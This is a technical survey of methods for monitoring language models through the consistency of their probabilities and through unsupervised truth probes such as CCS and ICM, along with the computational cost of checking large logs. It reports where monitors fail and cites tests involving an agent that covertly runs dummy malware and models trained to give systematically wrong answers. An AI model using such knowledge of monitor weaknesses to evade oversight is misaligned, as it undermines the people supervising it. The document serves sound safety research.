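Some recent models return a probability instead of text. Jev, which the company TypeSafe released in September 2026, takes a document and a yes-or-no question and returns the probability that the answer is yes. TypeSafe calls it a model for making decisions, and software that uses it may act when the probability passes a threshold. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested whether these probabilities are consistent with one another.

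They used 160 texts, each with three possible labels of which exactly one applied. For example, a second sentence might follow from the first, contradict it, or do neither. They asked separately whether each label applied, whether it did not apply, and whether one of the other two applied. They then asked which of the three was right. They put the same questions to Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model, with its reasoning turned off. They obtained Qwen's probabilities both from the chance that its first word would be "yes" and by asking it to write a number.

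| Result on 480 statements and their negations | Jev | Qwen, first word | Qwen, written number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average distance of the total from 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Pairs off by more than 0.1 | 19.0% | 66.5% | 11.9% |
| Pairs with "yes" more likely for both | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| Pairs with "no" more likely for both | 1 | 196 | 10 |

Jev had the lowest average error. Qwen's written numbers were less often off by more than 0.1, but when they were wrong, the errors tended to be large. Both sets of Qwen results come from the same model and questions, so much of the incoherence depends on how the checker obtains the probability. For monitoring stated beliefs, the written number is the better choice, because the first-word probability may not match what the model goes on to say.

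Li and colleagues asked Jev every question twice to see how much of its error was noise. The variation between repeats would have produced an average error of about 0.013 in a coherent model, so most of Jev's average error of 0.064 was real incoherence. The errors were largest where Jev was unsure. They averaged 0.142 when its probability for the label was within 20 percentage points of 50%, and 0.018 when it was at least 40 points away.

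They also found a bias without using any correct labels. Exactly one of three labels applies to each text, so a coherent model's probabilities for the three must add up to one, whichever label is right. Jev's yes-or-no probabilities added up to 1.14 on average, so software that compared each one with a fixed threshold would accept too many labels. Asking Jev to choose among the three labels avoids this problem because those probabilities do add up to one, but they differed from the yes-or-no probabilities by about 0.09 on average.

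### Testing many probabilities at once

A separate check for each kind of relation can miss a conflict that involves many answers, much as comparing flat statements in pairs can. Andrews and Sarkar instead search for the best possible Dutch book against a whole set of answers. Let pᵢ be the model's probability for event i, and let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. The bettor chooses a stake bᵢ on each event, with a negative stake for a bet against it, and the total size of the stakes can't exceed 1. The guaranteed profit is

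max over stakes b of [min over outcomes j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ)].

A linear program, a standard method for finding the best solution under linear constraints, can compute this profit exactly. The profit equals the smallest margin for which moving each probability by up to that amount can make the whole set coherent. For forecasts of 60% and 60%, the profit is 0.1, since lowering each by 10 points would make them coherent.

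In one example, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 that a stock's return would fall in two neighbouring ranges, and 0.8167 that it would fall in either. The last figure should have been 0.7833, the sum of the first two. A bettor who staked one third on each of the two ranges and one third against the combined range would make (0.8167 − 0.7833)/3, or about 0.011, whatever the stock did.

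Andrews and Sarkar gave 15 models a stock's returns for the previous 60 days and asked separately about 14 possible events on the next day. They did this for 100 combinations of stock and date. The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from 2025, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The most coherent model was therefore off by about 0.2 percentage points, and the least coherent by about 20. GPT-OSS-120B was more coherent than newer and generally more capable models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The ranking may partly reflect how much each model reasons by default, and it comes from a single kind of question.

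In further tests on GPT-OSS-120B, incoherence rose, in some cases by a factor of ten, when the prompt included a remark that should have made no difference, such as "I'm feeling really optimistic about this" or "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way". A number like 70% may pull the forecasts for an event and for its negation in the same direction, so that they no longer add up to one. Real conversations are full of such remarks, so a monitor that compares forecasts from different users' conversations should find more incoherence than one that asks its own questions in a fixed format.

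Repeating the questions and averaging the answers helped only a little, because 95% of the answers were the same all five times. Asking about all 14 events in one prompt removed nearly all the incoherence, so a checker that asked this way would have missed it. For Jev, though, asking all ten questions in one request made no measurable difference.

The method also works when nobody will know the outcome for years. When Andrews and Sarkar asked about a single day's return two, five or ten years ahead, the average profit was between 0.007 and 0.008.

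### Harder checks on newer models

The newest models pass simple checks more easily. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and found that their probabilities for a full set of alternatives typically added up to within two percentage points of 100%. The questions were about evidence in the prompt, whereas o1-mini made open-ended forecasts, so comparing the two results isn't a direct measure of progress.

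The models had more trouble when they had to infer something the prompt did not state. In one case, three sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close. Some sources are careful and others careless, and the prompt lists how often each source has been right before. The correct probability that one particular newspaper is careful is 25.8%. The plant has an 11.4% chance of closing if the newspaper is careful and a 37.4% chance if it is careless. By the expected-evidence rule, the overall chance is

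0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 ≈ 0.307.

Potash asked for each of these probabilities separately and compared the model's direct answer with the one its other answers implied. The average gap was about 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Potash mainly measures gaps in log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and on that scale they are 0.08 and 0.12. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 had an average gap of 0.37, or about 9 percentage points for a probability near 50%. Gaps were close to zero on simple problems that supplied every number. They were largest when the prompt described the evidence only in words and the question was whether several linked claims were all true. On those problems, the average gap was 0.80 for Haiku and 0.16 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

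Asking some questions in three wordings separated unstable answers from stable disagreements. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, 0.26. After Potash removed the estimated effect of wording, GLM's gap fell to 0.11, which could be zero given the small sample, while Gemini's was 0.28. Averaging over several wordings would therefore remove much of GLM's incoherence but little of Gemini's. A monitor should make the same comparison before it reports a violation, so that it can take more samples if the answer is unstable or send the question to a person if the conflict is stable.

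*OptimismBench* (2026) also found that a model can pass an easy check and often fail a harder one. Claude Opus 4.6, when tested in English, never rated a conjunction as more likely than one of its parts. But on questions where its probability should have moved steadily in one direction as some quantity changed, it moved the wrong way in 29% of comparisons. The rates for the other four models ranged from 28% to 33%. Such a reversal is weaker evidence of error than a conjunction rated as more likely than one of its parts if the expected direction depends on assumptions about the world and not just on logic.

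### Passing and failing for the wrong reasons

A model can pass some checks by being certain of everything. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, asked a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters how confident it was in its answers, and it nearly always gave a number close to 1. It therefore did well on checks that multiply or compare probabilities, since 1 × 1 = 1. But when its confidence in different answers to the same question was added up, the total differed from 1 by about 5 on average, even though only one answer could be right. A monitor should include at least one check that adds up probabilities in this way, especially if the model's forecasts cluster near 0 and 1.

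Matta and colleagues measured a model's confidence by how often 16 sampled answers agreed. They compared questions that take two steps with easier versions that supplied the answer to the first step. They counted a violation whenever the model was less confident on the easier version, which happened 31% of the time.

Some of these violations are probably false alarms. Suppose the question is where the founder of a company was born, and the easier version names the founder. A model that wrongly believes someone else founded the company may be sure where that person was born but unsure about the real founder. Its confidence would then fall when it learned the founder's name, even though its beliefs don't contradict each other. To avoid this, the checker should compare the answers as well as the confidence in them, and report a violation only when both versions got the same answer.

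Training can also reduce violations. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3 models on about 52,000 forecasting questions made from news articles. The training rewarded only accuracy and well-judged confidence, but the 8-billion-parameter model also became more consistent on Paleka and colleagues' long-term questions. *Revealed Rationality* proposes penalising incoherence directly during training. If a developer does that, the monitor should keep some kinds of check out of the training, because Paleka and colleagues found that correcting forecasts to satisfy one check did not reliably improve them on others.

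## Looking for consistency inside the model with unsupervised probes

A model that gives the same false answer every time, and keeps its related answers consistent with it, passes all the checks described so far. It may still represent the correct answer internally. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) describes how training can produce this difference between what a model says and what it represents. A model that learns to imitate human text may repeat common misconceptions, and one that learns to write text people rate highly may make errors that the raters can't detect. Information about what is true would still help such a model with many tasks, so it may have learned to represent that information.

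A probe might read that information from the model's activations. Researchers usually train probes on statements that people have labelled true or false, as Dies and colleagues did. But a monitor most needs help with questions that people can't label. If the labels contain human errors, the probe may also learn to predict what people believe instead of what is true. Burns and colleagues therefore proposed *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), which needs no labels. It takes the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to one, and applies it to the model's activations instead of its answers.

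### How contrast-consistent search works

CCS starts with a set of yes-or-no questions. It gives the model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and these two texts form a *contrast pair*. If the question has a clear answer, one text is true and the other is false. CCS records only the model's activations at the last token of each text, so the model doesn't have to write anything.

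The activations differ in one obvious way that has nothing to do with truth, because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove this difference, CCS averages the activations of all the "Yes" texts and subtracts the average from each of them, then does the same for the "No" texts. If φ(x⁺) and φ(x⁻) are the activations for a pair, and μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the two averages, the normalised activations are

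φ(x⁺) − μ⁺ and φ(x⁻) − μ⁻.

The probe multiplies each normalised activation by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. This gives p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text, which should be the probabilities that each text is true. Training adjusts the weights to make two penalties as small as possible, on average, over all the pairs:

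consistency penalty = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))²
confidence penalty = (the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻)²

Suppose the probe outputs 0.9 and 0.2. The consistency penalty is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence penalty is 0.2² = 0.04, for a total of 0.05. Neither penalty would work alone. A probe that always outputs 0.5 and 0.5 has a consistency penalty of 0, but its confidence penalty is 0.25. One that always outputs 0 and 0 has no confidence penalty, but its consistency penalty is 1. The total is zero only when one output is 1 and the other is 0.

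To answer the question, CCS averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which gives 0.85 here, so the answer is "yes". Training doesn't settle which end of the scale means "true", because a probe that outputs 1 for every false text and 0 for every true one also has no penalty. Burns and colleagues chose whichever reading matched more of the correct answers. They also outline a way to choose without labels, using conjunctions, but a monitor would probably use a few questions with known answers.

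### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models released between 2019 and 2021, using ten sets of questions on subjects such as the sentiment of film reviews and the topics of news articles. They left one model out of the averages because it had trained on most of these question sets. For the other five, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one label, and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. The accuracy of CCS varied about half as much between wordings of the questions as the accuracy of the models' own answers did.

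In one experiment close to what a monitor needs, Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before the real one to see whether the model would imitate the errors. Most of the models weren't affected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The CCS probe, applied to the same model's activations, stayed accurate, going from 82.1% to 83.8%.

An accuracy of 71% is still far too low to use for raising alarms. Suppose the monitored model is right 95% of the time, the probe is right 71% of the time, and their errors are independent. The probe would correctly contradict the model on about 3.6% of questions and wrongly contradict it on about 27.6%, so nearly nine in ten disagreements would be false alarms.

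### Many features satisfy the same rules

The earlier checks rely only on true answers being consistent. CCS relies on the converse, that whatever is consistent in this way is probably true. Burns and colleagues argued that few features inside a model other than truth would have this structure.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can get a perfect score by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the questions. For example, let h be 1 if a question contains an even number of words and 0 if it contains an odd number. A probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h outputs 1 and 0 for questions with an even number of words and 0 and 1 for the rest, so both penalties are always zero.

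A second theorem covers imperfect probes. Given any probe and any other way of sorting the questions into "yes" and "no", one can build a new probe that sorts them that way and has the same total penalty. On each question where the old probe disagrees with that sorting, the new probe outputs one minus each of the old outputs, so 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. The proof needs a small correction to the penalties, because the original formula favours low outputs. It gives the first pair a penalty of 0.05 and the flipped pair 0.02.

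The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training will find them. A linear probe may be unable to count words, and truth might happen to be the easiest feature to find in the activations, but Farquhar and colleagues point out that nothing in the method ensures this. They expected training to find whichever feature is most prominent, and tested this by adding a prominent feature of their own.

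In one experiment, a 70-billion-parameter model called Chinchilla had to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Each prompt described a character called Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, and added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "negative", chosen at random. Without Alice in the prompt, CCS and two other unsupervised methods classified the reviews well. When the prompt included her opinion, they predicted that opinion accurately and mostly failed to classify the reviews. A probe trained with labels could still classify them, so the activations still contained the right answer.

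The probe may have found Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues also give a simpler possibility, which is that it only detects whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matches the word at the end of the text. Either explanation is bad for a monitor, because real prompts often contain a user's opinion. If a user writes that the backup ends at 2:00, such a probe might detect whether the model's answer agrees with the user.

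In another experiment, the prompt showed Alice giving wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism, but never stated her opinion of the text in question. On texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes matched Alice's expected answer, while the rest gave the correct topic. The probes differed only in their random starting weights.

Farquhar and colleagues also compared CCS with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the differences between the two halves of each pair vary most. PCA has no explicit consistency rule, yet the two methods agreed more often than expected from their accuracies. This suggests that CCS's results come mostly from the contrast pairs and little from the consistency penalty. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that more consistency rules would solve the problem, since a character's beliefs can be just as consistent as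 the model's own.

### Three attempts at a repair

In *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), Laurito, Maiya and colleagues tried to remove distracting features before training the probe. In the Alice experiment, the prompts fall into two groups according to her opinion. *Cluster normalisation* finds such groups automatically and normalises the activations within each one. To avoid removing truth as well, it forms the groups from the average of the two activations in each pair. One half of the pair is true and the other false, so truth should mostly cancel out in the average. Alice's opinion is in both halves, so it remains.

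With Mistral 7B, this raised CCS's accuracy from 56% to 77% when the prompts contained Alice's opinion, and from 53% to 77% when they contained irrelevant random words. A probe trained with labels scored 85% and 94% on the same two tests. The problem may also be less severe than the first experiments suggested. Laurito and colleagues generally found that Alice's opinion had a weaker effect, and they couldn't reproduce the result about companies on any of three models.

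Cluster normalisation didn't make the probes less sensitive to wording. On a set of claims that included common misconceptions, CCS scored 66% with a plain prompt and 76% when the prompt introduced the answers as those of a careful Professor Smith. With cluster normalisation it scored 65% and 76%. Laurito and colleagues accept that their method doesn't separate what the model knows from what a simulated character would know.

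EleutherAI, a research group, published another repair, VINC-S, in 2024. It starts from the observation that PCA already favours a kind of consistency. If A and B are the scores of the two halves of a pair, then

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B).

The difference between the two halves' scores varies most when the scores vary a lot and when a high score for one half goes with a low score for the other, as it should for a statement and its negation. VINC-S weights these two terms separately. It also rewards probes that score paraphrases alike and, if some labels are available, probes that separate the labelled examples.

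EleutherAI tested this on models that had learned to make systematic errors when the prompt contained the name Bob and to answer truthfully when it contained the name Alice. It trained the probes on easy questions with Alice's name and tested them on harder questions with Bob's. In one comparison across all layers, the best versions of VINC-S had a 64.8% chance of ranking a random true statement above a random false one, compared with 63% for a simple probe trained with labels and 61.1% for the PCA method. The best versions gave no weight to negation consistency, since including it made the results worse. EleutherAI described the empirical side of the project as "largely unsuccessful".

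Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had better results with a method that doesn't use activations. *Internal coherence maximization* (ICM) searches for true-or-false labels for a whole set of statements at once, and uses the model's token probabilities to score each set of labels D:

U(D) = αP(D) − I(D).

I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one maths problem that are both labelled true. P(D) measures *mutual predictability*. For each statement, ICM shows the model all the other statements with their labels and records the log probability the model gives to this statement's label. P(D) is the sum of these log probabilities. It is high when the labels all follow a concept the model has learned, such as mathematical correctness, because the model can then predict each label from the others.

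ICM can't try every possible set of labels, so it starts by labeling about eight statements at random. At each step, it picks a statement, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labeled statements, and fixes any contradictions this causes. It keeps the change if U rises. If U falls, it may still keep the change, but is less likely to do so when the fall is larger or the search is further along. ICM can relabel statements, so it can correct early mistakes.

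Wen and colleagues trained Llama 3 models on the labels and compared these models with ones trained on reference labels. They also tested CCS on the same tasks.

| Task | ICM | Reference labels | CCS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judging solutions to school maths problems | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
| Judging answers about common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | 65.5% | 53.0% |

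The reference labels for the last task came from crowdworkers, and ICM outperformed those labels. It also helped train an assistant from Claude Sonnet 4 that matched, on average, one trained with the help of professional human labels.

Logical consistency contributed less to this than the name of the method suggests. The formula for I(D) counts each contradictory pair twice, so one contradiction lowers the score by 2. With α = 50, the value Wen and colleagues usually began with, the score drops by about the same amount when the probability of a single label falls from 90% to 86.5%. When they removed the logical rules, the best performance often stayed the same, but ICM was more likely to give every statement the same label. They consider mutual predictability more important.

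ICM also depends on whether the right concept is already salient to the model. Wen and colleagues invented a reader who prefers poems that mention the sun, then used ICM to judge which of two poems was better by that reader's standard. It did no better than guessing, because nothing about the task pointed the model to that preference. Monitoring has a more worrying problem when several concepts fit the data. The beliefs of a character, or of one political party, may predict one another as well as the facts do.

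### Tests with more realistic data

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual benchmarks make these methods look better than they are. In most of these benchmarks, truth is the most prominent feature, true and false examples are equally common, and every question has an answer. They built datasets that lack these advantages and tested CCS, PCA and a less compute-intensive relative of ICM, in which the model repeatedly relabels examples using its earlier labels as a guide. They also tried *easy-to-hard* training, in which a probe learns from labelled examples of an easy task (here, comparing the sizes of numbers) and is then applied to a hard one.

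One experiment added a prominent feature by giving Llama 3.1 8B pairs of solutions to maths problems, with a remark that a professor had reached the answer in one of them, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding extra punctuation to one of the solutions usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense by less than 2, probably because the model represents these features less prominently. Cluster normalisation did not appreciably help when the prompt mentioned the professor.

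The methods failed more seriously on a set of real political statements. The prompt was about factual accuracy, but nearly every method's labels matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. The exceptions combined many PCA probes. In a similar test on online comments, the prompt was about sexually explicit content, but most methods identified toxic comments at least as well as explicit ones. People monitoring a model therefore can't assume that a probe measures the property named in its prompt.

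For questions without answers, Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political opinions, such as views on how the law should treat gun ownership, and used the larger Llama 3.1 70B. A good method should give high scores to correct solutions, low scores to wrong ones and middling scores to opinions. They measured this with

½Var(G) / Var(X),

where G is the set of scores for the maths solutions and X is an equal mixture of maths and political scores. The result is 50% if the two kinds of statement have the same distribution of scores, and approaches 100% if all the opinions score close to the middle. Some methods had more than an 80% chance of ranking a correct solution above a wrong one, but none of the unsupervised or easy-to-hard methods reached 60% on this measure. They were about as confident about the opinions as about the maths. CCS mostly separated the maths from the politics.

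*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability (2025)* also points out that even CCS needs data with clear positive and negative cases. A work log contains many statements that are neither, such as "the new design is cleaner". The checker would have to filter these out before training the probe, and ignore any confident score the probe later gave to one.

Canavan and colleagues also tried two ways to make the methods more robust. First, they trained a single probe on both the CCS penalties for the hard task and labelled examples from the easy one. Second, they combined 128 or 256 probes, hoping that at least some had found the right feature. They weighted each probe either by whether it agreed with the majority or by how well it did on the easy labelled task. These methods sometimes did better, as with the political statements, but none worked reliably across all the tests.

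### Why mostly normal data is a problem

A deployed model is probably right most of the time, so a probe trained on the model's own statements would have few false ones to learn from. With so few, the normalisation step that removes the effect of the word "Yes" can also remove most of the truth signal from a typical true text. Suppose that truth adds 1 to some activation when a text is true and subtracts 1 when it is false, and that each "Yes" text is a logged statement followed by a question about whether it is true and the answer "Yes". If half the statements are true, the average over the "Yes" texts is 0, and subtracting it changes nothing. If 99% are true, the average is 0.98, and subtracting it reduces the value for a typical true text from 1 to 0.02.

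In this simple picture, if a share s of the statements is true, the remaining variance due to truth is 4s(1 − s) times what it would be in a balanced set. That factor is about 4% when 99% of the statements are true and zero when all of them are, so even a fairly weak distracting feature can become the most prominent one.

Canavan and colleagues' results on maths solutions partly fit this explanation. CCS and PCA did much worse when every solution in the training set was correct than when the set was balanced. But when every solution was wrong, they did about as well as with a balanced set, or better. By the same arithmetic they should have failed there too, so normalisation can't be the whole explanation.

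A second test, detecting sabotage, was closer to a monitor's job. Each example was a series of ten commands that an AI agent had run on a computer. In the malicious examples, the agent downloaded and ran dummy malware while appearing to work on its assigned task. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, no method that used them had more than a 75% chance of ranking a malicious series as more suspicious than a safe one. Easy-to-hard training, which doesn't use these examples, reached 87% with Llama 3.1 70B but only 67% with Llama 3.1 8B.

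Even the 87% may be slightly too high. A weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe series and in none of the malicious ones, so a probe might have relied partly on the difference in style to tell them apart.

Where possible, a monitor can balance its data by asking for comparisons and choosing the order at random, as in "Does the backup end before the build starts?" or "Does the build start before the backup ends?" About half the correct answers will then be "yes", whatever the facts are. This is better than adding the negation of every statement in the log, because if nearly all the original statements are true, nearly all the negations are false, and the probe could learn to detect the word "not". Comparisons don't help with questions about rare events, such as whether a command is malicious. For those, the results support using labelled examples from an easier task instead,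 at least with larger models.

### Whether a probe stays valid

A monitor that runs for months also needs its probe to keep working as the questions, the conversations and the model itself change. The weights of a linear probe define a direction in the model's activation space, which researchers call a *truth direction* if true statements lie further along it than false ones. Most studies that test truth directions under such changes train their probes with labels, so a lack of labels doesn't explain the failures below.

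There is some evidence that truth directions become more consistent as models improve. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on negated versions. The probes did no better than chance on any topic with Llama 2 7B. They did better than chance on four topics with Llama 3.1 8B and on all six with Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, though that is a low standard for a monitor.

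*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks (2025)* found less encouraging results. It compared probes from different tasks by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if two probes point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Most pairs scored below 0.5, and a probe worked on another task only when the two tasks' probes pointed in similar directions.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) examined every layer of several small models. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect on similar statements from layer 4 onwards. But between layers 4 and 10 it got negated statements almost exactly backwards, and it handled them well only from the middle layers. Testing the early probe only on plain statements would not reveal this. Probes at later layers also did poorly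 on harder statements. A probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a country ranked a true statement above a false one only 57% of the time when there were five cities, while a probe trained on the five-city statements did so 82% of the time.

The wording around a statement also affects the truth direction a probe finds. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple facts, the direction was almost at right angles to the one from the bare statements. Different versions of the instruction gave similar directions, though, and probes trained on simple arithmetic worked much better on facts when an instruction was included. A monitor should therefore put statements from the log into one fixed question format before probing them.

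Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, found the same dependence in probes for whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Two directions built from the same pair of prompt wordings but different examples had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different wordings averaged 0.37. Adding wordings made comparisons between models more reliable, while adding examples barely helped. These probes don't measure truth, but researchers often build truth directions by the same method.

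Long conversations can reverse a truth direction. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), Lampinen, Li and colleagues trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B with general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They included prompts that told the model to give opposite answers, so that the probe wouldn't just learn which answer the model was about to give. They then replayed conversations in which an assistant came to claim that it was conscious or a god. The probe still separated true from false answers to the general questions, but on questions about the subject of the conversation, it came to score the false answers as more factual than the true ones.

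The model's own accuracy on questions related to the conversation about the god fell from 78% to zero at the same time, so the probe was no help when stated beliefs had become unreliable. Adding a few questions with known answers to the conversation would have caught this only if they concerned the subject under discussion, because the probe still worked on general questions.

CCS did no better. It usually scored below chance on questions about the subject of a long conversation, and sometimes failed on the general questions too. Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations, and stories that were clearly fictional had much less effect. They think the model was playing a role rather than changing its beliefs, partly because the direction flipped back and forth when the model argued both sides of a debate. If so, a monitor should ask its questions in a new conversation to find out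 what the model usually represents as true. But the answers wouldn't show what the model is relying on in the original conversation, which may determine its next action.

Fitting a new probe for each context isn't reliable either. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B a secret number, 0 or 1, and told it to report the number truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Across 14 versions of the instructions, a probe fitted once, on the ally conversations for a separate reference version, had an 87.5% to 100% chance of ranking the two numbers correctly in the rival conversations. For probes refitted on each version's ally conversations, that chance ranged from 8% to 100%. For one version, the original probe scored 98.6% and the refitted one 8%, although both were perfect on the ally conversations.

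The truth and the answer the model is supposed to give are the same in every ally conversation, so we can't tell from this data which one the probe has learned. Normal data from a deployed model has the same ambiguity. The remedy is to include labelled cases where the truth and the expected answer differ. In a version of the game with Gemma 2 9B, this raised the probe's score at the final layer from 0.6% to 100%, though the better probe also had about twice as many training examples. The prompts stated the secret number, so the probe may only have read a copy of it, which is easier than finding what a model believes about the world.

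A probe may also stop working when the model is updated, because the model's weights change. Jayabahu cites work by Taufeeque and colleagues in which, after further training of four models, probes had on average only a 37.6% chance of ranking examples correctly on unfamiliar subjects. That training wasn't designed to fool the probes. If the new version is a different size, the old probe may not fit it. Llama 3.2 3B has 3,072 activations at each position in a layer and Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096, so a probe for one has the wrong number of weights for the other. The operator should therefore keep a set of labelled questions for testing the probe after every update, including some with prompts that push the model towards a false answer.

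## What more computation for the checker buys

A checker with more computation can repeat questions more often, compare larger groups of statements, reason for longer about each group, or choose more carefully which groups to examine. Each method finds different errors, and some produce false alarms faster than they find contradictions.

### How the work grows

A log of 1,000 statements contains 499,500 pairs, about 166 million trios and about 41 billion groups of four. If a language model took one second to judge each group, it would need about six days for the pairs, five years for the trios and 1,300 years for the groups of four. Running many copies in parallel would shorten the wait but not reduce the total computation.

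Checking statements as they arrive spreads the work out, but each new statement requires more checks as the log grows. Adding a statement to a log of 1,000 creates 499,500 new trios to check, and adding one to a log of 2,000 creates nearly two million. In general, n statements contain roughly nᵏ/k! groups of size k, so doubling the log multiplies the number of pairs by about four, trios by about eight and groups of four by about sixteen.

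The conflicts about the backup and the card numbers each involved three statements, but some conflicts involve more. For example, a model might say at different times that job A finishes before job B starts, B before C, C before D, and D before A. Any three of these statements can be true together, but all four can't. A similar cycle of ten jobs would pass every check on groups of nine or fewer statements.

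*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) describes this as a ladder of increasingly large checks. The paper tests a model's probabilities with Dutch books, sets of bets that are certain to win, and limits each bettor to at most k related statements at a time. The profit that these bettors can guarantee never falls as k rises, and it reaches the full incoherence of the set when k covers every statement. For a fixed k, the time needed to check all the permitted bets is polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of statements. Checking the whole set at once is *NP-complete*, as is deciding whether a set of true-or-false statements can all be true together. No known method solves every such problem in polynomial time, and most computer scientists think none exists. A checker with limited computation therefore has to stop at some k.

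A solver does less work than the number of groups suggests, because it tests a whole set of statements in one call. A program can find the cycle of jobs by following the arrows from one job to the next, in time roughly proportional to the number of statements. NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and real logs are often much easier to check. The number of groups matters most when a language model has to judge each one, as it does when the statements are too loosely worded to translate reliably into logic.

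### When the search may never end

A solver can show that a set of true-or-false statements is satisfiable by finding an assignment that makes them all true, which anyone can then check quickly.

In richer logics, confirming consistency can be harder than finding a contradiction. First-order logic adds words such as "every" and "some", which let a statement cover infinitely many cases. If a set of first-order statements is contradictory, the contradiction has a finite proof, so a program that tries all possible proofs in order of length will eventually find it. If the set is consistent, the program may run forever. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can correctly decide in every case whether a set is consistent.

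Suppose the monitored model says that a clean-up script will never stop by itself, and the checker has the script's code. Running the script for long enough will reveal the error if the model is wrong, but no amount of running can confirm that the model is right, because the script might still stop later. Sometimes the checker can prove from the code that the script never stops, but no method works for every script.

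Most statements about dates, capacities and yes-or-no properties fit into simpler logics, in which a solver always finishes given enough time. It may still reach its time limit first. The checker should record timeouts as undecided, because counting them as passes would make the parts of the log that are hardest to check look the most consistent.

Testing a model with questions has a similar asymmetry. Fluri and colleagues point out that one counterexample is enough to show that a model breaks a rule, but for most rules it is hard to prove that the model never does. Consistency is hard to prove even within a fixed set of documents. For Semnani and colleagues' benchmark of Wikipedia facts, annotators read an average of 21 passages before labelling a fact consistent. The researchers treat that label as strong evidence, not proof, because nobody could search the whole encyclopedia.

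### The price in false alarms

Examining more groups also gives the checker more chances to be wrong. Suppose that 20 of the 499,500 pairs in a log really conflict. The checker catches 18 of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the other pairs, which would be very good for a language model. It still raises about 499 false alarms, so the share of its alarms that are real is

18 / (18 + 499) ≈ 3.5%.

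For half of the alarms to be real, the checker could wrongly flag only about one pair in 28,000. At the same 0.1% error rate, checking trios would raise about 166,000 false alarms.

The share of alarms that are real can fall as the log grows. If the number of real conflicts rises in proportion to the number of statements, a log of 10,000 statements has 200 conflicts among about 50 million pairs. The checker catches 180 of them and raises about 50,000 false alarms, so only 0.4% of its alarms are real. If conflicts instead grow as fast as pairs do, the share stays at 3.5%, but people have a hundred times as many alarms to read.

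One remedy is retrieval, in which the checker compares each new statement with only the 20 most similar earlier ones. This takes about 20,000 comparisons instead of 499,500. Another is to judge each alarm a second time, which takes little computation because there are far fewer alarms than pairs. The table assumes that retrieval pairs up the conflicting statements in 15 of the 20 real conflicts, and that the second judgement keeps 90% of the real alarms and 5% of the false ones.

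| Method | Comparisons | Real alarms | False alarms | Share real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every pair, judged once | 499,500 | 18 | 499 | 3.5% |
| Every pair, alarms judged twice | 500,000 | 16 | 25 | 39% |
| Retrieved pairs, judged once | 20,000 | 13–14 | 20 | 41% |
| Retrieved pairs, alarms judged twice | 20,000 | 12 | 1 | 92% |

The last method does 4% of the work and produces a list people can read, but it misses eight of the 20 conflicts. That is often a good tradeoff, since the first method catches about six more conflicts but mixes them in with 499 false alarms.

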